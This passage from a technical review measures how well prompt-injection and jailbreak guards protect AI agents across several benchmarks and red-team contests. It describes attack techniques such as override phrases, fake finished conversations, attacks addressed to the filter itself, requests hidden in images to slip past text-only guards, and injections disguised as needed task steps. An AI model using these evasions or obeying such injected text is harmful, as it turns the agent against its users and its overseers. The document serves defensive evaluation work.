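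These reductions in attack success are no use to a developer, because they came largely from agents being unable to do much at all. Even without an attack, agents behind Protect AI's detector completed at most 1.7% of their tasks, and agents behind PIGuard completed 1.7% to 18.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 72% of the tasks with no guard, 13% with PIGuard, and none with Protect AI's detector. Both detectors had trouble telling harmless instructions from malicious ones, and agents on AgentDyn need the harmless ones to finish their tasks.

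Prompt Guard 2 made little difference to how many clean tasks most models completed. GPT-4o completed 53% without the guard and 60% with it. GPT-4o mini was an exception, falling from 47% without the guard to 30% with it.

### A familiar template can lower the baseline

The newest models' resistance on AgentDyn may be partly specific to the attack it uses. Li and colleagues think many newer models have been trained on widely used attack templates, and they describe their attacks as relatively weak against the latest models. When they wrote new attacks by hand to fit each scenario, attack success rose from 0.4% to 2.1% on GPT-5-mini and from 0.9% to 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It barely changed on GPT-5.1, going from 5.0% to 5.6%.

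These baselines are still low, but on Claude Sonnet 4.5 the tailored attacks succeed about three times as often as the standard template, so a guard has more to prevent. The comparison of guards used only the standard template, so it doesn't show whether Prompt Guard 2 would stop the tailored attacks. An injection written to fit the task may well contain less of the override language that the classifier detects.

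### How wording affects detection

Wang and colleagues tested Prompt Guard 2 on InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the model reads one poisoned tool output and the attack succeeds if the model makes the attacker's tool call. In the plain version, the output contains the injected instruction. The enhanced version adds an order to ignore all previous instructions before the injected one, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of override language.

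| Injection | Base model | No guard | Prompt Guard 2 | PromptArmor | DataFilter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | GPT-4o | 34.4% | 33.8% | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| Plain | Llama-3.1-8B | 23.1% | 21.8% | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| Enhanced | GPT-4o | 38.6% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Enhanced | Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

On both models, Prompt Guard 2 reduced attack success by more than 99% when the injection contained the override order, and by at most 6% when it didn't. The small reduction without the order is clearly due to low detection, because the baselines are too high for a floor effect and the result is the same on both models. It also fits the classifier's stated scope.

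The same classifier's results on AgentDojo show how detection and baseline interact. Wang and colleagues ran four kinds of attack against GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The direct attack is a plain instruction, and the "ignore previous" attack adds an override. The "important instructions" attack is written as an urgent message from the user, much like AgentDyn's template. The "tool knowledge" attack adds details such as the name of the user or the model. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of user tasks completed.

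| Attack on GPT-4o | No guard | Prompt Guard 2 | PromptArmor | DataFilter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 81.4% | – / 71.1% | – / 72.2% | – / 79.4% |
| Direct | 3.1% / 72.9% | 2.5% / 72.8% | 0.0% / 70.0% | 1.2% / 73.1% |
| Ignore previous | 3.2% / 72.3% | 0.2% / 29.5% | 0.0% / 69.3% | 0.1% / 72.7% |
| Important instructions | 42.2% / 46.7% | 25.9% / 35.7% | 2.5% / 67.1% | 0.2% / 72.5% |
| Tool knowledge | 42.5% / 45.8% | 35.7% / 38.7% | 0.4% / 67.7% | 0.0% / 72.4% |

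Prompt Guard 2 cut the success rate of "ignore previous" attacks by 94%, but GPT-4o already resisted nearly all of these, so the rate fell by only 3 percentage points. The guard cut the success rate of "tool knowledge" attacks, which worked on GPT-4o more than 40% of the time, by just 16%. It was best at catching attacks that the model would have resisted anyway, which is the negative covariance described earlier.

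In the "ignore previous" row, the guard prevented 3 successful attacks in every 100, but it discarded so much data that the agent completed 43 fewer tasks in every 100.

### Chat-safety classifiers on a command-line benchmark

Prompt Guard 2 was designed to detect prompt injection. In INFUSE, the benchmark of command-line agents, Nguyen and colleagues tested two classifiers that were designed to judge chat messages instead, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. Each has 8 billion parameters, about 90 times as many as Prompt Guard 2.

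INFUSE has 40 tasks and 56 attack scenarios. The agent carries out each task by issuing one shell command at a time, and the injections sit in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and command output. Without a defence, the 19 models' attack success rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%, with the highest on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The lowest rate was on the Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs cut short by the cost cap, and the next lowest was 8.4%, on both GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5.

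The researchers compared defences on five models, using the deliberately difficult subset of 20 attacks and up to ten tasks. The guard checked each piece of text before the agent read it, and the system replaced anything flagged as malicious with a fixed placeholder.

| Defence | Average ASR, five models | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | – | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 44.0% | 14.2 points | 24% |
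| Qwen3Guard | 43.8% | 14.4 points | 25% |
| Paraphrasing of the text | 41.9% | 16.3 points | 28% |
| Hardened prompt (not an input guard) | 14.3% | 43.9 points | 75% |

Most attacks succeeded without a guard, so a low baseline can't explain the guards' poor results. With either guard, the attack success rate was still about three-quarters of what it was without one.

One likely reason is that the text was unfamiliar to the guards. One of the 20 attacks asks the agent to lower the version number in a project file, and another asks it to require an old version of a software library with a known security hole. A classifier trained on harmful chat is unlikely to flag either, because both read like routine maintenance. The guards' instructions may also have been a problem. Nguyen and colleagues asked them whether a text was an attempt to override instructions or inject malicious behaviour, which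 is a different task from judging whether a chat is harmful. The researchers limit their conclusion to this configuration, and a detector trained on injections might have done better or worse on the same texts.

The success of the hardened prompt doesn't prove that these injections were easy to detect, because an agent that ignores every instruction in its data doesn't have to distinguish malicious ones from harmless ones.

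The undefended runs of Qwen3-4B covered only the seven most vulnerable of the ten tasks, whereas the guards ran on all ten. Across the whole benchmark, undefended attack success averages about 43% on those seven tasks and 37% on all ten. A guard that blocked nothing could therefore seem to remove about a seventh of the attack success on Qwen3-4B, so the true effect of the two classifiers may be somewhat smaller than 25%.

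A language model assigned the scores, and it tended to miss successful attacks. Compared with human annotators, it missed 24 of 60 runs in which the agent had complied, though the sample deliberately included many disputed cases.

### What a high-risk subset implies for strong models

The 14-point reduction applies only to those five models and to tasks chosen because attacks succeed on them. Choosing such tasks is a reasonable way to test a guard, since a guard can show little benefit where attacks rarely succeed. When tasks were not limited to the most vulnerable ones, the same 20 attacks succeeded 9.5% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 15.0% against GPT-5.4. If the guards also stopped a quarter of successful attacks there, they would lower these rates by only 2.4 and 3.8 points.

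Even the figure of a quarter might not hold for models that are vulnerable to different attacks. The five models were GPT-4o mini, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-4B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which included none of the strongest models in the benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues show the results for each model only as box plots, so readers can't tell from the averages whether the guards helped the more susceptible models more. The experiment is good evidence that these classifiers detect little in this setting, but it provides almost no evidence about how much a competent guard would help a strong model.

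### Filters that remove the injection

The paraphrasing defence in INFUSE has the agent's own model rewrite each piece of text as neutral information and drop any commands, instead of blocking the text. This raised attack success by 2.5 points on GPT-4o mini and 4.9 points on Qwen2.5-14B. A rewrite can turn a command into what looks like a factual requirement, which an agent may still act on.

For DataFilter, Wang and colleagues trained a model specifically for cleaning, starting from Llama-3.1-8B and about 19,000 ordinary examples, each with an instruction and some data. They inserted the instruction from one example into the data of another, at the start, at the end or somewhere in the middle, and trained the filter to return the original data. If *u* is the trusted prompt, *x* the data with the injection and *x*<sub>clean</sub> the data without it, training minimises

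$$L(\theta)=-\log p_\theta(x_{\text{clean}}\mid u,x),$$

which rewards the filter, with parameters *θ*, for assigning a high probability to the correct clean text. The training set also includes untouched data, so that the filter learns to leave harmless text alone. Some examples break off abruptly, because early versions tended to invent an ending after deleting an injection. For structured tool output, software filters each field separately and then reassembles the whole.

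An early version of DataFilter that didn't see the user's prompt reduced attack success on AgentDojo to zero, but only by deleting every sentence that looked like an instruction. The final version is almost as secure and lowers task completion by only 2 points when there is no attack. Under the two most successful attacks, agents complete 72% of tasks with DataFilter and about 46% with no guard, because the filter removes the distracting instructions and keeps the data. Nobody has reported a test of DataFilter on AgentDyn, where every task depends on harmless instructions and the filter would have more chances to delete something useful.

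Wang and colleagues also tested guards in front of two models with very different baselines. They used SEP, a set of ordinary requests with an instruction inserted in the data, rather than an agent benchmark. An attack succeeds if the answer to the inserted instruction appears in the reply. The results in the table are averages over six kinds of attack. DataSentinel is a detector that gives a deliberately vulnerable model the data and a string to repeat, and treats a failure to repeat the string as a sign of an injection.

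| Guard | ASR on GPT-4o | ASR on Llama-3.1-8B | Relative reduction, GPT-4o | Relative reduction, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1% | 83.2% | – | – |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 12.6% | 67.6% | 16% | 19% |
| DataSentinel | 2.9% | 9.9% | 81% | 88% |
| PromptArmor | 3.0% | 22.6% | 80% | 73% |
| DataFilter | 2.1% | 3.3% | 86% | 96% |

Each guard's relative reduction is similar on the two models, but its absolute reduction is five to six times larger on Llama. DataFilter, for example, prevents 80 successful attacks per 100 on Llama and 13 on GPT-4o. A constant catch rate would produce roughly this pattern. The comparison covers a wider range of baselines than the chatbot studies did, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the very low baselines of newer models remain untested here.

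The results also show that a resistant model can hide a guard's low detection rate. One of the six attacks adds a fake question and answer to make the conversation look finished, then presents the injected instruction as the next request. With PromptArmor in place, this attack succeeded 3.6% of the time on GPT-4o and 58.5% on Llama. The detector was GPT-4.1 in both cases, so it must have missed, or only partly removed, more than half of these injections. Testing PromptArmor on GPT-4o alone would barely reveal this failure, because only 4.9% of the attacks worked on that model without a guard.

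These results may understate how well PromptArmor works. Its developers, Shi and colleagues, hadn't released their code, so the DataFilter team rebuilt the system and changed the detection prompt. The rebuilt version still did well on AgentDojo, where at most 2.5% of attacks succeeded. It did worse on the faked conversations, which is consistent with the earlier caution about PromptArmor's 0.13% miss rate.

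### Attacks written with the filter in mind

GPT-4o's low baseline on SEP also depended on the wording of the attacks. Wang and colleagues wrote attacks that address the filter directly, for instance by telling it that the injected instruction is the clean data it should return. Without a guard, these attacks succeeded 72.2% of the time on GPT-4o and 77.6% on Llama. DataFilter cut the rates to 1.0% and 0.3%. Its absolute benefit on GPT-4o therefore rose from 13 points to 71, although the model and the filter were the same.

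A much stronger attack uses a language model to keep rewriting the injection, with knowledge of the defence in place. On AgentDojo, it succeeded in every case without a guard, in 94% of cases with Prompt Guard 2, 93% with PromptArmor and 83% with DataFilter. The injections that got past DataFilter were often written to look like a necessary step in the user's task. According to one, an article was only a stub, and the agent had to open another web page to get the full text for its summary.

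## Studies of which component stopped the attack

A low attack success rate behind a guard doesn't show that the guard lowered the rate, because the base model might have resisted the same attacks on its own. Suppose a model would refuse 95 of 100 attacks, and a guard in front of it blocks 80 of those 95 and none of the other 5. The guard's log lists 80 blocked attacks, but 5 attacks succeed with or without the guard.

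The guard's share of refusals is easy to confuse with its causal effect. The share is the number of prompts the guard blocks divided by the number that either the guard or the model refuses. The causal effect is the absolute reduction in attack success from adding the guard. In the example, the share is 80 out of 95, or 84%, and the causal effect is zero.

The guard's share of stopped attacks overstates its contribution because the guard reads each prompt first, so a blocked attack is counted as the guard's even when the model would also have refused it. The share can't be lower than the guard's detection rate, because the number of attacks stopped can't exceed the number of attacks. A guard that blocks 80% of attacks therefore has a share of at least 80%, even in front of a model that would have refused them all.

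### Separating the guard's blocks from the model's refusals

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured both quantities for guards in front of vision-language models, which read images as well as text. Because they studied harmful requests rather than prompt injection, their results show how to work out which component refused, but not how well a guard stops injections.

When one of the researchers' guards blocks a prompt, the software returns a fixed refusal message and never calls the model, so no prompt is both blocked by the guard and refused by the model. The researchers count the guard's blocks by searching the stored responses for that exact message, and a language-model judge counts the refusals among the rest. Anyone who has kept the responses from an old experiment can do the same without running the model again. The match has to be exact because a looser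 one would also count similarly worded refusals from the model as blocks.

The study applied the method to WildGuard, a text-only classifier, placed in front of two open models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each test used 100 harmful requests.

| What WildGuard read | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the model | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
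| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

An attacker can reduce the share of attacks WildGuard blocks to 0% by putting the request in an image, because WildGuard then receives only the placeholder text. It also blocked none of 200 harmless requests presented as images, so its verdict was the same whatever the image contained.

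The 99% share comes from the evaluation setup and can't occur in practice. The evaluator's software gives the guard the original request from the dataset and gives the model the disguised version, but a real guard receives only what the attacker sends. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to a reference implementation that stores a single prompt for every stage of the defence. They found that other released evaluation code makes the same mistake easy, but found no other results inflated by it.

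In the prompt-injection benchmarks they discuss, the guard reads the same text as the model, so this error cannot occur. A similar error could occur if an evaluator gave the guard only the injected sentence instead of the whole web page.

The three settings differ in more than what the guard read, because only the requests in images were undisguised. The comparison between 41–45% and 99% is less confounded because the attacks were identical. The researchers chose this analysis after collecting their first results, but its predictions held in 20 further tests.

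### How much attack success changed

Zhang and colleagues ran requests disguised as programming or logic exercises both with and without a guard, WildGuard. The table compares attack success in the two cases.

| Base model and disguise | Guard's share, reading what was sent | ASR, no guard | Reduction, reading what was sent | Reduction, reading the original request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, programming | 45% | 57% | 9 points | 56 points |
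| InternVL3-8B, logic | 41% | 39% | 14 points | 38 points |
| Pixtral-12B, programming | 44% | 60% | 16 points | 59 points |
| Pixtral-12B, logic | 41% | 51% | 20 points | 50 points |

The realistic reductions range from 9 to 20 points, although WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 prompts in every test. Many of the prompts it blocked would therefore have failed anyway. The 9-point reduction could be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the reductions ranged from 14 to 28 points, so the differences between the four rows are too uncertain to interpret.

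Giving the guard the original request made its benefit look 2.5 to 6 times larger. The distortion was worse for ECSO, a defence in which the model checks its own answer and may write a new one, rather than an input guard. ECSO appeared to reduce attack success by 8 to 38 points when it had the original request, but it made no significant difference in any of the four tests when it had only the text the attacker sent.

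The base model mattered much more when the requests were not disguised. The next table includes Llama Guard 3, which reads only text, and GuardReasoner-VL, which also reads images.

| Guard and location of the request | Base model | Blocked, of 100 | Guard's share | ASR, without → with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, text | InternVL3-8B | 100 | 100% | 5% → 0% |
| | Pixtral-12B | 100 | 100% | 45% → 0% |
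| Llama Guard 3, text | InternVL3-8B | 81 | 84% | 5% → 5% |
| | Pixtral-12B | 81 | 89% | 45% → 9% |
| WildGuard, image | InternVL3-8B | 0 | 0% | 8% → 7% |
| | Pixtral-12B | 0 | 0% | 60% → 59% |
| GuardReasoner-VL, image | InternVL3-8B | 99 | 99% | 8% → 0% |
| | Pixtral-12B | 98 | 100% | 60% → 2% |

WildGuard blocked every request written as text, so it was credited with 100% of the stopped attacks on both Pixtral and InternVL3. Without it, however, 45 of those attacks would have succeeded on Pixtral and only 5 on InternVL3. When the request was in an image, GuardReasoner-VL cut the attack success rate on Pixtral from 60% to 2%, while the two text-only guards left it at 59% and 61%.

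Without a guard, a third model, Qwen3-VL-8B, obeyed 3% of the requests in text and 6% of those in images. A perfect guard could therefore have lowered attack success by at most 6 points, so the researchers compared the guards' block rates on that model instead.

Llama Guard 3 blocked the same number of text requests whichever model was behind it, but the share of otherwise successful attacks it stopped seems to have differed sharply between models. On Pixtral, it stopped 36 of 45 (80%), close to its detection rate of 81%. On the two resistant models combined, 8 text requests succeeded without the guard and 7 with it. If the guard had been equally likely to block any request, only one or two would have succeeded with it. Llama Guard 3 probably missed the few requests that these models obeyed, perhaps because they were less obviously harmful. Eight successes are too few for certainty, and they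 may not be independent, because both models received the same requests.

The counts of model refusals are less reliable than the counts of blocks. InternVL3 refused 75 of the 100 image requests with no guard and 91 behind WildGuard, which blocked none. The model received the same inputs both times, so the difference must come from variation between runs or from the scoring.

### Applying the method to prompt injection

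A model that resists an injection usually ignores the injected instruction and finishes the user's task without refusing anything, so a count of refusals would miss most of its resistance. Some guards also remove a web page or a sentence without producing a refusal message. For injections, researchers therefore have to compare the guard's verdicts with what happens on the model without the guard, as Hossain and colleagues came close to doing with ChannelGuard.

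### Correlated failures in a stack of jailbreak defences

Developers who combine defences often assume that the defences fail independently, so that two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested how far this holds for seven jailbreak defences around two open models: Vicuna-7B, which is easy to jailbreak, and Llama-2-7B, which refuses far more. They note that their results don't cover prompt injection.

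They measure dependence with φ, the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. It is 0 if two layers fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. If the layers' separate failure rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, Littlewood and Strigini's covariance equation puts the share of prompts on which both fail at

$$p_1p_2+\varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

For two layers that each miss 10%, a φ of 0.5 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 5.5%.

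The formula requires both layers to face the same prompts, but an attacker usually writes different prompts for different defences. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore distinguish three quantities to estimate, or estimands:

- Behaviour-level co-vulnerability is how often the same harmful goals are achievable against both defences, with prompts tailored to each.
- Prompt-level co-failure is how often the same prompt defeats both defences.
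- The assembled-stack residual is the attack success rate when the attacker targets all the layers together.

Only prompt-level co-failure fits the formula, and only the assembled-stack residual describes what an attacker can achieve against the whole system.

For the behaviour-level estimate, an automated search tailored attacks to each defence on Vicuna. The correlation (φ) between pairs of defences ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, excluding the guard model, an 8-billion-parameter classifier that checks prompts and responses. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared weaknesses than they may seem, because when the researchers ran the same search three times against Vicuna with no defence, the results of the three runs also correlated, with an average φ of 0.620.

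That average is the null, and a pair's correlation is informative about the defences only if it exceeds this level. Five of the 15 pairs exceeded it by at most 0.026, while the three estimates used to calculate the null differed by up to 0.094. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any pair of defences shares a special weakness. The defences still tend to fail together, mostly because some harmful goals are easier to achieve than others. Adjusting for how often each goal was achievable on the undefended model reduced the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171.

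On Llama-2, the attack succeeded too rarely for this comparison to work. The three estimates of the null ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, and the difference between any two defences was within the same margin of uncertainty.

### Multiplying the same model's resistance several times

The results on Vicuna also show that multiplying the attack success rates of separate defences, an easy mistake to make with guards, can overstate their combined protection. Each of the six defences other than the guard model left attack success between 65% and 75%. Multiplying the six rates predicts that 14% of attacks would succeed against all six together, but 57% succeeded when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the assembled stack.

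The product is far too low mainly because each of the six rates already includes Vicuna's own resistance, so multiplying them counts that resistance six times. Vicuna's undefended attack success rate was 74%, so most of the defences barely changed it. Starting from 74% and applying each defence's relative effect once gives a prediction of 64%, much closer to the measured rate. This is only a rough check, because the attacker used different prompts against each defence.

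Alotaibi and Ahmed's own comparison counted the goals on which each of the six defences had failed when tested separately. The result, 47%, was also lower than the attack success rate measured on the assembled stack. Adding the guard model lowered the measured rate to 2.3%, but the guard model alone had lowered it to 3.0%. The other six layers made no detectable difference to its protection.

### Overlap between a defence and the base model

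The study's prompt-level experiment is the most relevant to input guards. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final attack prompts from searches against each of the seven defences and the undefended model, 800 in total. They then ran all 800 on the undefended model and against every defence. The table shows the results on Vicuna for the defences most relevant here.

| Defence | Blocked, of 800 | ASR | φ with the undefended model |
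|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.5% | – |
| Filter for improbable text | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 7 | 72.8% | 0.981 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 30 | 71.1% | 0.942 |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% | 0.071 |

Here φ compares the outcome of each attack with and without the defence, so a value near 1 means that the defence changed almost nothing. The filter for improbable text and another defence both blocked nothing, and the φ between them was 1.000. Without the undefended results, this would look like two working defences that miss the same attacks.

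For a defence that only blocks, φ depends on just the baseline *a* and the catch rate on successful attacks *c*:

$$\varphi^2=\frac{(1-c)(1-a)}{1-a(1-c)} .$$

This follows because every attack that succeeds with the defence also succeeds without it. The formula matches the values in the table almost exactly and makes the results on Llama-2 easier to interpret.

On Llama-2, the probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts (64%), but its φ with the undefended model was 0.965. The filter for unusual tokens blocked 295 prompts (37%), and its φ was 0.520. Without a defense, attacks on Llama-2 succeeded 42% of the time on one set of these prompts and 15% on another. For any overall baseline up to 42%, the formula implies that the probe caught 4% to 7% of the attacks that would have succeeded, while the filter caught 61% to 73%.

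The probe blocked far more prompts than the filter but prevented far fewer jailbreaks. Unlike the filter, which reads only the prompt, the probe reads the model's internal state, so it isn't an input guard. The filter's success also depended on the attacker ignoring it. When the search tailored 100 prompts to the filter, the filter blocked none of them.

The guard model's benefit depended just as much on the attack. On Vicuna, the original search succeeded 74% of the time without a defence and 3% of the time behind the guard model, a reduction of 71 points. A second kind of attack used a language model to rewrite its prompts after reading the target's replies. The guard model reduced its success rate by only 3 points, from 22% to 19%, although this attack tried only a thirtieth as many prompts. Attacks on a defence started from prompts found against the bare model and then continued searching.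 This gave them an advantage over the undefended runs, so the 3-point figure may understate the guard's effect on identical prompts.

### Rule-based and language-model gates

Layers built in different ways might share fewer weaknesses. Yang tested this with the gates on agent actions mentioned earlier, using 1,119 written examples, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. One gate was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the other four were general-purpose language models acting as judges.

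| Pair of gates | Misses of each alone | Joint misses expected if independent | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one of the judges | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge caught only about half of the dangerous actions that the first had missed. The rules caught nearly 90% of that judge's misses, about as many as expected if the two failed independently. An action counts as caught in these rates if a gate refers it to a human reviewer.

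Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

$$n=\frac{\ln P}{\ln g},$$

where *P* is the joint miss rate and *g* is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two judges in the table, *n* is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. If referrals to a human count as misses, pairs of judges are worth 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, all four judges together about 1.7, and the rules with one judge 1.9 to 2.1.

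Using judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. A DeepSeek model was tested on two of the three sets of examples, and pairing it with any of the other judges was equivalent to only about 1.3 layers. Adding the rules to a panel of three judges caught 17 to 28 more dangerous actions, depending on the panel, while adding a fourth judge instead caught 0 to 13 more.

Yang found no significant correlation between the failures of the rules and those of the judges, but the uncertainty was too large to establish that they fail independently. A statistical test designed to show near-independence did not show it. On a separate set of risky commands collected by another team, the failures of the rules and judges were about midway between complete overlap and independence. Many of these commands were hard for every gate.

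Independent failures also help little if a layer misses many dangerous actions. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in examples about cloud services and other areas they were not written for. Even if its failures were independent, a layer with that miss rate would let through about half of what the other gates missed.

Yang found the correlations between judges to be similar to those in the earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, where φ ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. The revised study reports a narrower range and adds the comparison with undefended runs, which weakens the case that the defences caused those correlations. Yang tested all the gates on the same fixed examples, so variation in an attacker's search can't explain the overlap between judges. Shared difficulty explains some of the overlap, with estimates ranging from 32% to 62%.

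### When a moderate correlation means complete overlap

Neither study measures the overlap between the prompt injections an input guard stops and those the base model resists. Alotaibi and Ahmed come close with their undefended runs, but only for jailbreaks and in a single round of tests. Yang's experiment has no base model, because each example is an action that an agent has supposedly already proposed. It also doesn't include an attacker who adapts to the gates.

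It is tempting to borrow Yang's correlations to predict how a guard and a model would combine. A language-model guard might share more weaknesses with the base model than a rule-based guard would, but resisting an instruction during a task and judging an action are different jobs. The same φ can also mean very different things at different failure rates. If *p*₁ is the smaller of two failure rates and *p*₂ the larger, the highest possible value is

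$$\varphi_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}} .$$

If a model obeys 2% of injections and a guard misses 10%, the correlation φ between their failures can be at most 0.43. At that value, the guard misses every injection that the model obeys, so attack success stays at 2%, whereas independent failures would reduce it to 0.2%. Yang's two judges also had a φ of about 0.43, but each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, so adding one to the other still halved the misses.

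## Repeated-attack tests of frontier models, with safeguards on and off

Most single attacks on the strongest models fail, but attacks can succeed several times as often when the attacker keeps trying. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 proprietary models for Cisco, which sells guardrails for AI systems. They sent each model about 2,000 single prompts and about 470 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker adapted to the model's replies. Against GPT-5.4, 2.7% of the single prompts and 24.7% of the multi-turn attacks succeeded. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 3.6% (as reported by SC Media) and 16.2%. A guard that stopped half of the successful attacks on GPT-5.4 would lower the success rate by about 1.4 percentage points for single prompts and 12.4 for multi-turn attacks.

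These rates are only loosely related to prompt injection, because many of the attacks were jailbreaks that asked for hate speech, profanity or other harmful content. The two sets of attacks also seem to differ in more than the number of turns. Against Amazon's Nova Micro, 64.9% of single prompts succeeded but 30.9% of multi-turn attacks did, and the other two Nova models showed the same pattern. An attacker can always start a conversation with the single prompt, so extra turns can't explain a lower rate. Differences between the attack sets may also account for part of the rise on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

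When Conley and Chang switched on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 88.3% to 43.5% without any guard. Cisco concluded that security has to move outside the model, to guardrails and monitoring. But the study tested the models without filters, so although it found successful attacks that a guard might prevent, it provides no evidence that a guard would prevent them.

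### A public competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* gives baselines for injection alone. The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The model used ordinary tools such as email in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a graphical interface in 8. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to trigger. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model's reply also hid it from the user.

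Participants made 271,588 different attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate was 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8% on Kimi K2, 1.3% on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. The contest did not test guards in front of the models. Meta had trained one of the models, SecAlign-70B, to resist injections, but it was one of the open models, which were generally less resistant than the Claude and GPT models.

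The denominator includes every message that participants tried, including those they never submitted for judging. Counting only the 67,634 submissions would give an overall success rate of 12.8%. The low rates per attempt also don't show how many targets participants eventually broke. In about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, they found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

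The same model has had very different success rates in other tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark that used attacks it calls "very strong".

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Public competition, per attempt | 0.5% |
| Public competition, scenarios with at least one success | 35% |
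| Successful attacks from the competition, rerun | 2.5% |
| Cisco, single prompts, including jailbreaks | 2.2% |
| Cisco, multi-turn attacks, including jailbreaks | 11.2% |
| Earlier Gray Swan benchmark, 1 attempt | 4.7% |
| Earlier Gray Swan benchmark, 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Earlier Gray Swan benchmark, 100 attempts | 63% |

If attempts were independent, a 4.7% chance of success per attempt would give a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in 100. The measured rates are lower, probably because some of the benchmark's targets are much harder than others. Even so, the number of successful attacks a guard could prevent on this model ranges from almost none to many, depending on who is attacking and for how long.

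### Attacks that work on strong models

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all the models. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model 44–81% of the time, depending on the model. So the attacks that beat a strong model are mostly a small subset of those that beat weak ones.

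A detector could catch nearly every attack collected from Qwen and still miss all 44 that work on Opus 4.5. Those 44 would be a far better test of what the detector adds to Opus 4.5, although the paper doesn't report running a detector on them. The overlap makes it unlikely that a guard would reduce single-attempt attack success by more percentage points on the strong model than on the weak one.

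Attacks didn't always work a second time, even on the model they had originally succeeded against. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Anyone testing a guard on these attacks would therefore also need to rerun them without the guard.

Some of the successful attacks should be easy for a guard to learn to detect. In one group of 63, attackers used nearly the same text to tell the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. This template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A guard that compares texts by meaning, such as Hossain and colleagues' ChannelGuard, might catch most of the group after seeing one example. Attackers could then change the template, and the competition doesn't show how much harder that would make their attacks.

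The participants had more information than most real attackers, who can't see the user's conversation and may not know which tools the agent has. But they had only one turn to influence the model. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Gray Swan has since held further rounds of the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

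### Anthropic's tests with probes on and off

The most useful evidence on safeguards for the strongest models comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports attack success with and without extra safeguards for four models in coding, computer use (where the model controls a graphical interface) and web browsing.

In coding and computer use, the added safeguard is a set of "probes" that, much like an input guard, inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. But some probes read the model's internal state, as the one in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study did. Anthropic doesn't say in its account of these tests whether its own probes do. If they do, each model has in effect a slightly different guard.

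The attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. "Thinking" in the table means the model reasoned at length before acting.

| Setting and model | ASR per attempt, no probes | With probes | Relative reduction | Scenarios with a success, without → with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
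| **Coding** | | | | |
| Opus 4.8, no thinking | 17.44% | 4.11% | 76% | 38 → 26 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, thinking | 7.03% | 2.09% | 70% | 23 → 15 |
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.56% | 0.18% | 68% | 13 → 4 |
| Mythos 5, thinking | 0.45% | 0.41% | 9% | 8 → 11 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 0.41% | 0.18% | 56% | 8 → 4 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.31% | 0.09% | 71% | 7 → 5 |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 0.29% | 0.13% | 55% | 6 → 5 |
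| **Computer use** | | | | |
| Opus 4.8, thinking | 7.14% | 5.11% | 28% | 7 → 8 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, no thinking | 6.21% | 3.75% | 40% | 9 → 9 |
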